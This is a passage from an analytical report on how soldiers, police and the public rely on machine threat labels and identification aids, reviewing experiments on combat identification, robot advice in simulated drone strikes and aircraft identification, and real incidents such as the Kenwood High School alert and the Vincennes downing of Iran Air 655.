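The Toronto team also asked participants how reliable they believed the aid was and how much they trusted it. Participants who believed it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief in the aid's reliability and reliance on it were not highly correlated. The team concluded that trust is an intermediary between the two.

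The correlations fit that account. If belief and trust correlate at 0.5, and so do trust and reliance, a simple chain would produce a correlation of only 0.25 between belief and reliance. But the correlations cannot show which way the influence runs. A participant may say he trusts the aid partly because he has noticed himself following it.

In a further experiment, researchers varied how the aid was activated and the form of its answer, because real prototypes differed from the simulated ones in these respects. Participants' trust changed, but their reliance generally did not. This is a reason not to treat trust as a substitute for behaviour, since soldiers could report trusting one design more but shoot the same people with either.

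Much recent American work concentrates on measuring trust. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, including exercises with armed drones and four-legged robots. They wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones were not designed for weapons in battle. The questions did not group together as expected in the analysis, and they concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. At a live-fire event, all three drones broke and the robot malfunctioned, so only four of the robot's six operators completed a round of practice. They also measured the performance of 26 soldiers in a virtual environment, which is more relevant here than trust, but they do not report rates of mistaken shots.

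### Putting the reliability on the display

A reliability figure that a soldier hears before a mission will be out of date if conditions change, so Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways of displaying the aid's current reliability during the task. Some versions used a symbol that became fainter and more broken up as reliability fell, while others used a graphic that showed reliability as a proportion. They also varied whether this information was part of the friend-or-unknown answer or separate from it.

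Bryant reports that the integrated displays brought reliance closer to what the aid's reliability justified. The degrading symbol improved participants' sensitivity. Integration may help because a soldier looking through a gun sight has no time to read two things and combine them. A faint "unknown" shows both the answer and its low reliability. But the display can only be as good as its estimate of reliability, and for the "unknown" answer that estimate requires knowing how many enemies and civilians are nearby.

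Two equally reliable machines can also differ in important ways, such as how often they give false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a simulated search for underwater mines, with and without an automated recogniser. The recogniser's sensitivity stayed the same, but partway through the study it switched between a low and a high rate of false alarms. The researchers told one group about the change and left the other to discover it.

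To see why the rate matters, suppose one machine marks 69% of mines and 7% of harmless objects, while a second marks 93% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of about 2. A mark from the first machine multiplies the odds of a mine by about 10, and a mark from the second only by 3. The absence of a mark divides the odds by 3 with the first machine and by 10 with the second. A user who knows this should give a mark less weight, and the absence of a mark more weight, when using the second machine. His general readiness to report a mine should hardly change, since the number of mines is the same.

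The informed group's readiness stayed about the same, while the uninformed group's appeared to depend on the machine's setting. The informed group also trusted the machine more. But with the high false-alarm rate, sensitivity was lower than when people searched without a machine.

In Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*, Jamieson is more optimistic about a later Canadian project on infantry rifles. He argues that automation can help even if it isn't as good as a human soldier, provided that a person still pulls the trigger and understands the machine's faults. The project's simulator showed yellow boxes around some of the figures in the rifle sight. Participants learned beforehand how reliable the system was, usually between 50% and 100%, and whether it was more likely to detect soldiers or civilians. Hollands told Motherboard that people detected targets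 much better with the system, whichever way it was biased.

He also said that people who knew of the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. This can be sensible, because if a system rarely overlooks friends, a person without a box is less likely to be one. But disclosure can then increase a machine's influence as well as restrain it, so the figure people are given needs to be accurate. Finding more targets also doesn't necessarily mean shooting fewer of the wrong people.

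### Expecting an enemy in the same simulated village

Bryant's project also tested a written warning, which allows a rough comparison with the police experiments. Twenty-eight Canadian reservists patrolled a village in a modified version of the computer game Unreal Tournament. They met soldiers one at a time and decided whether each was friendly, neutral or hostile, and whether to engage him. Before some blocks of encounters, they read that there was a general threat.

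After reading of a threat, the reservists reported more hostile contacts. They did not correctly identify significantly more enemies, but they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies marginally more often. Bryant takes this as a sign that expectations may contribute to the killing of friends and civilians. The evidence is slight, since each reservist had only 48 encounters, half of which served as a baseline. The effect is in the same direction as the American police results. Mitchell and Flin's result was null, although they also used a threatening briefing and not a report about a particular object.

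The project had expected this effect because, in its model, a threat briefing raises the level of arousal at which a soldier starts. The model resembles the drift diffusion model. Arousal rises and falls as the soldier notices a rifle or a familiar uniform, until it reaches the point at which he treats the person as hostile. In Johnson's photograph task, a warning changed the evidence rather than the starting level. The reservists' errors fit either explanation.

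A related experiment by Defence R&D Canada (2009) used the device's "friend" answer as one of several cues, along with uniforms and equipment. Bryant reports that participants shot more friends when friends might have a conspicuous feature normally associated with enemies. When enemies' features were uncertain instead, participants shot fewer enemies but no more friends. A friend with a dead transponder is similar to a friend with an enemy feature in that he gives no "friend" answer, as one would expect of an enemy, but the experiment varied appearance and behaviour, not transponder failures.

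These experiments all took place in front of screens. Bryant had planned a field test and considered using an exercise at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008. He cancelled the test because the exercise offered no way to measure the relevant human decisions directly, and because the forward air controllers, who make key identification decisions, were helping to run it. His project also found that what soldiers learn before a mission, such as the terrain and local culture, contributes greatly to correct identification, and friend-or-unknown devices do not provide this knowledge.

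### Software that estimates the threat

Newer systems use cameras and recognition software, so they can classify people who carry no transponder. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* describes work on small drones that would detect threats automatically and relay the information to an infantry squad. Such an aid can label someone as an enemy, which a friend-or-unknown device cannot do.

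Such software can reduce mistakes about unarmed people. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), participants searched images for armed individuals with and without the help of a real neural network. Both stronger and weaker performers mislabelled fewer unarmed people as targets when they had its help. However, they were searching still images, not deciding whether to fire at someone approaching them.

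In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) tested 36 active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality. They analysed results from 29 after removing poor data, including periods when eye tracking suggested drowsiness. A uniformed figure walked briskly towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to judge from the figure's camouflage whether it was friendly or an enemy, while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. Some figures wore one side's camouflage pattern, and others wore a blend of the two.

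In one condition, a plain box surrounded the figure. In the others, the box also had a simulated threat gauge above it, shown as either a bar that filled up or a row of ten dots, with a scale from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The gauge reading changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

The gauges made little difference to errors overall. The interesting result is for figures in pure camouflage that started at the greater distance. The first two columns below come from Gardony and colleagues, and the last two are estimates that assume half the figures were enemies.

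| Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong | Friends called enemies | Enemies called friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 18% | 38% | 10% | 55% |
| Bar | 39% | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Dots | 33% | 37% | 29% | 42% |

The estimates are needed because the share of "enemy" answers that are wrong depends on how often soldiers answer "enemy" as well as how often they mistake a friend for one. If friends and enemies appear equally often, the share of all answers that are "enemy" must be (0.5 − b) ÷ (1 − a − b), where a is the share of "enemy" answers that are wrong and b is the share of "friendly" answers that are wrong. For pure camouflage, this averages 36% across both distances and all three displays. The soldiers' actual share was 34%, which is close enough to make the assumption of an equal mix plausible.

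With the plain box, the soldiers were reluctant to call a distant figure an enemy, which Gardony and colleagues attribute to military training in avoiding friendly fire. The gauges removed that caution, and by these estimates soldiers mistook about three or four times as many friends for enemies as they did with the plain box. They also recognised somewhat more of the real enemies, but not enough to offset the added mistakes, so the total error rate rose from about 33% with the plain box to 35% with the dots and 39% with the bar.

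These figures are imprecise. The plausible range for wrong "enemy" answers is 6% to 34% with the box and 20% to 47% with the dots. The range printed for the bar does not include its average, presumably a misprint. Gardony and colleagues found caution with the box and none with the gauges, but they did not show directly that the gauges reduced caution. Judging from the ranges they give, chance could account for the difference.

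They conclude that soldiers trust the gauge more when the target is hard to see. Relying more on outside information when the view is poor makes sense if that information is equally good at every distance. But this gauge was least accurate when the figure was far away, which is also when the soldiers may have relied on it most. They took only 3.3 seconds on average to answer, so a distant figure had come only a few metres closer by then.

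Repeating the experiment with a gauge of constant accuracy would show whether relying on it at long range helps or harms. A repeat could also provide usable response times, which this experiment lacks because a programming error delayed those for distant figures by about a second. Without them, it is impossible to tell whether the gauge made soldiers readier to answer "enemy" before they had made out the camouflage or changed how they interpreted the camouflage.

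## Machine advice in simulated air strikes and aircraft identification

In Gardony and colleagues' experiment, the gauge changed while the soldier was still looking at the figure. Other researchers have tested how often people change their answer after a machine contradicts it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people decide on simulated drone strikes with advice from a robot.

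### A robot with random opinions

The first experiment had 135 undergraduates, and the second had 423 American adults who took part online. Each participant sent a simulated drone to 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick, which meant enemy fighters, and four with a tilde, which meant civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its mark and stayed on the screen. Participants said whether it had shown enemies or allies and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the robot gave its assessment, they answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile or leave.

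Beforehand, the experimenters showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. They also explained that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so a participant could not protect the innocent by never firing.

The robot disagreed with the participant's first answer on half of the trials, whether or not that answer was right. It had told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were up to them. In fact, it could not process images. Participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

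| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

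Just before the missile decision, the robot commented again, so anyone who had resisted it once came under pressure a second time.

The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reported that two-thirds of subjects let the AI influence their decisions. The paper's figure is the share of disagreements in which people gave way to the AI, about four of each person's six in the second experiment, and does not show how many people ever did so. A news item from the University of California, Merced reported that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, but this covers only the trials on which the robot disagreed. Final accuracy across all trials in the first experiment was about 63%.

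The 41.3% in the second experiment is hard to reconcile with the other results. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy after a disagreement would have been about 45%. Holbrook and colleagues report that people reversed wrong answers more readily, so accuracy should have been above 45%. The true fall in accuracy may therefore have been smaller than reported.

They call the participants' behaviour overtrust. Measured against the robot's real accuracy, it was, since ignoring the robot would have produced the most right answers. But participants could not know this. If a person is right with probability p and believes the robot is right with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated, then after a disagreement

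odds that the first answer is right = p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

The odds are even when the two are equally accurate. The students' 58% is roughly what one would expect if they thought the robot was about as accurate as they were.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have suspected a fault in a robot that disagreed with them half the time, but 12 trials are too few to justify that suspicion. Someone who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time on about a third of trials, and would have about a one-in-six chance of disagreeing with it six or more times in 12. Someone who thinks they are only guessing would expect to disagree with the robot half the time, however accurate it is.

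### Towards killing and towards sparing

A hostile label is a classification, made by a machine and shown to a human, of a person or object as an enemy or a threat. The robot's disagreements resemble hostile labels only when the participant had answered "ally" and the robot's answer was "enemy". The other disagreements pushed the participant towards sparing the target.

Holbrook and colleagues' regressions show that people reversed a first answer of "enemy" more readily than one of "ally". In the first experiment, the odds of reversing the identification were 1.6 times as high after "enemy" as after "ally", and the odds of a missile decision against the first answer were 2.1 times as high. In the second, the ratios were 1.6 and 2.3. The paper does not give percentages for the two directions, so the next table converts these ratios into approximate percentages, assuming that half of the first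 answers were "enemy".

| First answer and robot's opinion | Identification reversed, experiment 1 | Missile decision reversed, experiment 1 | Identification reversed, experiment 2 | Missile decision reversed, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ally", then robot says "enemy" (towards killing) | 52% | 53% | 62% | 57% |
| "Enemy", then robot says "ally" (towards sparing) | 64% | 71% | 72% | 76% |

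Holbrook and colleagues take the difference as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill, even in a simulation. They suggest that people in real situations may be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back. By these estimates, participants still followed the robot's advice in more than half of the cases where it advised a strike on someone they had taken for a civilian.

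The first experiment's figures also allow an estimate of how often people ended up making each kind of mistake. For accuracy to fall to 53.8%, students must have reversed about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. If they were equally good at remembering both marks, this gives:

| | Civilian targets called enemies | Enemy targets called civilians | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
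| First answer | 28% | 28% | 1.2 | 0 |
| After the robot said "enemy" | 61% | 10% | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| After the robot said "ally" | 7% | 70% | 0.9 | +1.0 |

The first column almost matches the rates of false shots in Taylor's first experiment (28%, 62% and 6%). This is a coincidence, since the two tasks have little in common and the students' figures are for identifications, not missiles fired. In both tasks, however, an uninformative statement roughly doubled one type of error or sharply reduced it, depending on its content.

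The robot's opinion moved the students' criterion by about 1.8, more than four times the shift that the written warning produced among students in Johnson and colleagues' Study 3. A shift of that size would have been about right if the robot had been correct 70% of the time, whereas Johnson's students gave their warnings too little weight. Holbrook's participants had unlimited time to answer, could not look again at the mark they had to remember, and heard a confident speaker contradict them directly. Any of these could explain the stronger response, but nobody has tested them separately.

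### The robot's appearance and people's confidence

Half of the students in the first experiment sat two metres from a life-size humanoid robot with a moving face, and the other half saw the same robot projected on a screen. This made no difference to how often they reversed their decisions.

The second experiment compared three robots on participants' own computers. People reversed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid, 68.9% with a plain machine that had cameras and the same speech, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts in a text box and did not speak during the task. The text box is the closest of the three to a label on a weapon operator's screen, and people deferred to it almost as often as to the humanoid. Holbrook and colleagues report a modest effect of human-like interaction, based on a model that also included the trials on which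 the robot agreed. The differences between the percentages alone could be due to chance.

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and their own at 2.9. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their answers partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not just to be agreeable. That is plausible, but participants gave the ratings after the task, and some may have rated the robot as more intelligent because they had already deferred to it several times.

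The robot's answers also affected people's confidence. Average confidence in the first answer was about 55 in both experiments. It rose by 16 points when the robot agreed, although the agreement was no evidence that the answer was right. When the robot disagreed, people who kept their answer became 8 to 9 points less confident. They had started at about 66, compared with about 49 for those who changed their answer. Deferring when unsure is sensible with a good adviser. The rise after agreement is more troubling for a supervisor, the person who must approve, refuse or stop a weapon's attack, because a false hostile label that matches his own mistaken suspicion will make him more confident in that suspicion.

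Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they get a recommendation, or giving the recommendation only to those who ask for it. In their experiments, participants had already recorded an answer and a confidence rating, with no time limit, before the robot gave its advice. Committing to an independent judgement first therefore seems to be weak protection on its own when that judgement is uncertain. The experiments did not test giving advice only on request.

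They also had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people gave way because the adviser was a machine.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared machine and human advisers in a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024.

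Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy, and participants could keep or change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described it either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was right, regardless of the description. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and answered only once.

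People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The adviser must have contradicted them in about half of all the rounds with advice, so they changed their answer after at most 46% of contradictions. Holbrook's participants reversed about 30% and 35% of their identifications over all trials, including those on which the robot agreed with them.

Machine advice had no consistent advantage over human advice. People switched most often on the human analyst's advice when advisers were described as well tested, but more often on the algorithm's when advisers were still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public may prefer an algorithm to a human analyst even when both are still in training. The descriptions had little effect in their regressions, where extensive testing raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points for the algorithm and 1.6 for the analyst. The Canadian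 experiments with combat identification aids gave people a reliability figure rather than a description, which may be why reliability information had a clearer effect on reliance there.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's reliance on AI depends on what they know about it. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand a subject. They predicted that people with no background in AI would reject its advice too often (algorithm aversion), while people with a little would show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Experts would fall in between. The table gives the estimated probability of switching after advice from the algorithm, with other factors held at their averages.

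| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (what people have heard or read) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and use of applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve has the predicted shape, but its right-hand end is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a combined index that went up to about 0.9, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly.

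Switching is also a poor measure of automation bias here, because most people could hardly do the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53%), when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, and should follow it nearly every time if it really has been tested extensively. By that standard, people with a moderate background in AI may have relied on the algorithm too little.

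Better evidence that a background in AI helps comes from people who did badly in practice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at this group's switches that made an answer either right or wrong. The share that made it right rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. People who did well in practice switched less. After advice from the algorithm, those with a perfect practice score changed 18% of their answers, compared with over 25% for those who got no practice answers right.

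Horowitz and Kahn do not separate switches to "enemy" from switches to "friendly", so their study cannot show whether people resist a hostile label more than a friendly one.

### Advice that comes after the answer

In both studies, the machine gave its advice after the person had made a first judgement, so the studies measure how people revise an answer under advice, not how an expectation changes what they see. Taylor's officers and Johnson's participants had the warning in mind when the object appeared, so it could influence how they interpreted a dark shape in a hand. Holbrook's robot gave its advice after the mark had gone, when it could make people doubt their memory of a tilde or a tick but could not change how the mark had looked to them.

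Seeing a machine's label before forming a judgment could make the label more or less influential than seeing it afterwards. People who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it, so the same advice would have more influence if it came first. But an experimenter who asks a question, contradicts the answer and then asks again is all but encouraging people to change their answer. A supervisor who sees the label from the start gets no such prompt to compare it with his own view, because he never forms one without it. Only experiments that vary whether the label or the image comes first can show which effect is larger.

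Asking people for an answer before they see the machine's label has the advantage of showing what each person would have answered without it, so an experimenter can count the right answers that people changed after seeing it. When the label comes first, the experimenter can only compare groups.

### West Point cadets

Most of the participants in these studies were civilians. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had been to university and had taken the earlier survey in 2022.

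The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from the algorithm. In the main comparison, the rates were 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public, but these are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. A regression limited to easier rounds with wrong advice gives about 8% and 18%. The ratio is similar, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

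Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did, 44.4% compared with 45.1%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion. The cadets' figure is doubtful. It represents 229 of 516 rounds, but the advice can have been correct in only about half of the 516, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes cadets who had no reason to change their first answer because it was already right, which would make it a very weak measure of aversion.

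The paper also reports overall switching rates inconsistently. Its tables give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers much less often than the public.

Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's description. According to the rates in the text, they switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in training. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human made no significant difference. Members of the public in the matched group did not respond significantly to either the adviser's level of testing or whether it was human.

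Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in military decisions and AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public group, and people who can identify the aircraft themselves need advice less. The difference remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only crudely. The cadets were also all from one American institution and mostly men, and they took the survey three years later, after chatbots had made many people familiar with AI and its mistakes.

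The result therefore gives some reason to expect trained military personnel to make fewer errors than the public, at least when they can check the machine's answer themselves. But the cadets were students who answered a survey for a small course credit, and the task involved no decision to fire. No published study appears to have used soldiers, police officers or drone crews to repeat Holbrook's experiments.

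*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study, compared robot and human advisers on ethical military decisions. Participants advised by the robot often doubted that it had any moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." When they followed its advice, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. As with Taylor's officers, the reasons they gave may not be what influenced them. But if the distrust is real, it may not extend to a machine labelling a target hostile, because the label looks like a statement of fact. A supervisor could refuse to let a machine decide whether killing is right but still accept its identification of the enemy.

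## Incidents in which a machine reported a threat that was not there

In the simulated air strikes and the aircraft task, the person making the decision received the machine's advice directly. In real incidents, the advice may pass through several people first, and any of them can leave out the doubts that came with it, as the call taker did before the shooting of Tamir Rice. The incidents below became public because armed people aimed or fired at someone harmless, so they cannot show how often machines raise false alarms, but readers can use them to trace a warning from its source to the person holding the weapon.

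### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, sixteen-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, eating a bag of Doritos after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches images from thousands of security cameras for guns, and it flagged what Allen was holding. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that its monitoring team had looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school district as verified.

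The district's safety staff disagreed and cancelled the alert within two minutes. The times come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a school-safety facilitator with the county police review the alert and cancel it |
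| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The principal therefore passed on a warning that had been cancelled 11 minutes earlier. Maryland's inspector general for education found, The Baltimore Banner reported, that the principal had received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image on a phone, which made it easy to miss the second text cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

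Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Under the district's rules, only the safety staff were supposed to call the police, and everyone else got alerts "for awareness". In practice, sending the alert to those other people let the warning bypass the review. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team. "Principals are not security experts," its director of school safety told the Banner.

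The warning also became much stronger between the software and the patrol car. The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. Suppose that an alert meant a 1% chance of a gun, and that the officers thought the report of a person with a weapon was 65% likely to be right, which was the accuracy of gun reports in the National Policing Institute's study of police shootings. The odds of a gun would then have risen about 180-fold, even though the only new information about Allen was that three reviewers saw no gun. For someone who had the sensitivity of Johnson's students and thought both errors equally bad, the best criterion would have been +3.2 after the alert and −0.43 after the report. We don't know how much the officers trusted the report, and some alerts that required a call may not have involved guns, but no plausible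 correction would close the gap.

Allen said that about eight police cars pulled up and officers pointed guns at him. He raised his hands, and the officers handcuffed and searched him but found no weapon. If he had reached quickly into a pocket instead of raising his hands, the scene would have resembled Taylor's second experiment, in which most of the officers who were already aiming shot the man with the phone.

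The officers saw the flagged image only after the search. According to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, several of them thought the object looked more like a bag than a weapon, and The Baltimore Banner quotes one as saying, "AI is not the best." Omnilert maintains that most people would still take the object for a gun. The officers had just learned that there was no gun, which would make anyone more likely to see a bag. The company has an interest in the mistake looking reasonable, and it has declined to share the image. A fair test of both claims would be to show the image to people who know nothing else about the incident, after telling half of them that software had detected a gun.

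In *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, Tsui and Sottile quote the company's view that the process "functioned as intended". The review did work, in that trained people looked at the image and rejected it, but cancelling the alert in the software did not stop a telephone call. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports a related point from the inspector general, that the district loses control of the alert once the police are involved.

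Only the software had reported a gun, so the police would almost certainly not have come without the alert. It is much harder to say whether they would have approached Allen differently if they had known the report came from a camera program, or whether they would have responded the same way to a mistaken human caller.

### Fireworks after a gunshot alert in Chicago

The ShotSpotter system detects gunfire and alerts the police to its location. At about 11:30 p.m. on 25 January 2024, three Chicago officers responded to a ShotSpotter alert in the 8500 block of South Winchester Avenue. According to preliminary findings by the city's Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA, 2024), the officers saw a juvenile standing near a house, and as one of them got out of the car, there was a loud bang, which turned out to be fireworks. That officer fired towards the boy and missed. Nobody had fired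 at the officers, and they recovered no weapon.

A ShotSpotter alert gives a location but doesn't identify a shooter. Even if the alert is correct, the person the police find there may be a victim, a neighbour or someone who has just come outside. The officers had no description that could have ruled the boy out. In this respect the alert resembles the general threat briefings that British firearms officers heard, and differs from Taylor's message that a particular man was holding a gun.

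The alert could still have changed how the officer interpreted the bang. Fireworks and gunshots sound alike, so an officer who has come to look for gunfire has more reason than usual to think he has heard a shot, and that inference may be reasonable. But he would need evidence about the boy to conclude that the boy was attacking, and according to the published account he had very little time to get any.

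It is unclear how long the officer had been out of the car when the bang came. COPA places the bang at the moment the officer left the car. News descriptions of the video suggest a longer search. HuffPost describes officers looking around with flashlights before the bang, and WBBM Newsradio's *Oversight agency reveals CPD officer fired weapon at boy who lit firework* describes them walking through an alley. An officer who had been searching in the dark for a gunman might well react differently from one who had just arrived.

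It is also unclear from COPA's statement what set off ShotSpotter. It may have been the boy's earlier fireworks, in which case the alert was false, or real gunfire unrelated to him. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about false machine warnings than Kenwood. The effect of the alert also cannot be separated from that of the bang, which could have startled an officer who was there for any reason. Researchers could separate the two in a simulator by playing the same bang to officers responding to a gunshot alert and to others responding to a noise complaint.

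In their first public account, police repeated the officer's mistake about the sound. Hoodline (2024) reports that they said someone had fired on the officers. They also called the boy a "man", though officers at the scene had put his age at "maybe 14 or 15". On the video, the boy can be heard shouting that it was just fireworks.

### The airliner that became an F-14

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) combines his report with the comments of two of his superiors.

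The Airbus took off at about 06:47 GMT from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield that airliners shared with military jets. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew had heard that F-14 fighters had recently moved to Bandar Abbas and that Iran might attack over the American holiday weekend.

Regional directives required ships to identify all aircraft coming from Iran as assumed enemies, and the crew designated this one "unidentified assumed hostile" before they knew anything else about it. The label applied equally to airliners and fighters, so its likelihood ratio was 1, and it gave no reason to suspect this aircraft more than any other from Iran. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later ordered a correction to the directives.

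At about 06:50 an operator trying to query the airliner's transponder saw a military code that Iranian F-14s used. The airliner never sent that code. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the area his equipment queried didn't automatically move with it, so for almost 90 seconds he was still querying the airfield. The code most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far because of the weather.

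The code appeared once. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew entered that identification into Aegis, the ship's combat system, which combines radar, computers and displays. Someone who read "F-14" on a display could not tell that it came from one momentary reading. Several crew members also thought the ship's signals intelligence room had reported an F-14, which the staff there denied. One officer suggested the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the identification.

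A minute later the crew of the Vincennes told the regional task force commander that an F-14 was approaching and asked for his agreement to shoot it down. He agreed, provided that they warned the aircraft first. He had no live data of his own to check the identification against, so his agreement did not independently confirm it.

The ship's captain, Will Rogers, held fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, because his crew had detected no radar signals from it. When it was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, who passed information to the rest of the team over an internal voice circuit, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers decided to fire about 20 to 30 seconds after the first report.

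The Vincennes later sent a message describing the target. Most of the details were wrong:

| | The ship's message | What the investigation established |
|---|---|---|
| Type | F-14 | Airbus A300 |
| Transponder | Military code used by F-14s | Civilian code throughout |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 13,500 feet when hit, after a continuous climb |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |

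One crew member remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced that figure to its altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

Aegis had recorded the climb accurately, but the large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude in real time, and he was concentrating on the gunboats. Small readouts at the operators' consoles showed the exact altitude. Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had one directly in front of him and did not check it. He said he "had no reason to doubt" the men who reported the descent.

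### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew remembered a descent that the ship's computers had not recorded. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that after hearing about the F-14 code, the coordinator appeared to have distorted information in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The investigation called this scenario fulfillment. As Crist described it, a man who is certain he faces an F-14 that is ignoring his warnings may reject whatever doesn't fit and misperceive the rest.

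Scenario fulfillment is close to Taylor's account of confirmation bias, but it implies a much stronger effect. Taylor's officers had a fraction of a second to identify an object in a moving hand, whereas the coordinator had a number that kept rising. In the photograph task, a warning led participants to treat a phone as weaker evidence against shooting. Scenario fulfillment would have led the coordinator to treat evidence against an attack as evidence for one, and none of the experiments described earlier found an effect that strong.

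An ordinary mix-up is also possible. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, or that others heard his ranges as altitudes. The range was falling while the altitude rose, so either mistake could have produced a report of a descent. Crist notes that the coordinator reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate someone would get by reading miles as thousands of feet. This fits the theory well but doesn't prove it.

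The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers another explanation. When Rogers asked about the aircraft, he used a tracking number, 4474, that the computer had since reassigned to an American jet. The answer, that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, was true of the jet. This would also explain the wrong speed, which a confusion between range and altitude would not. It less clearly explains the coordinator's repeated reports.

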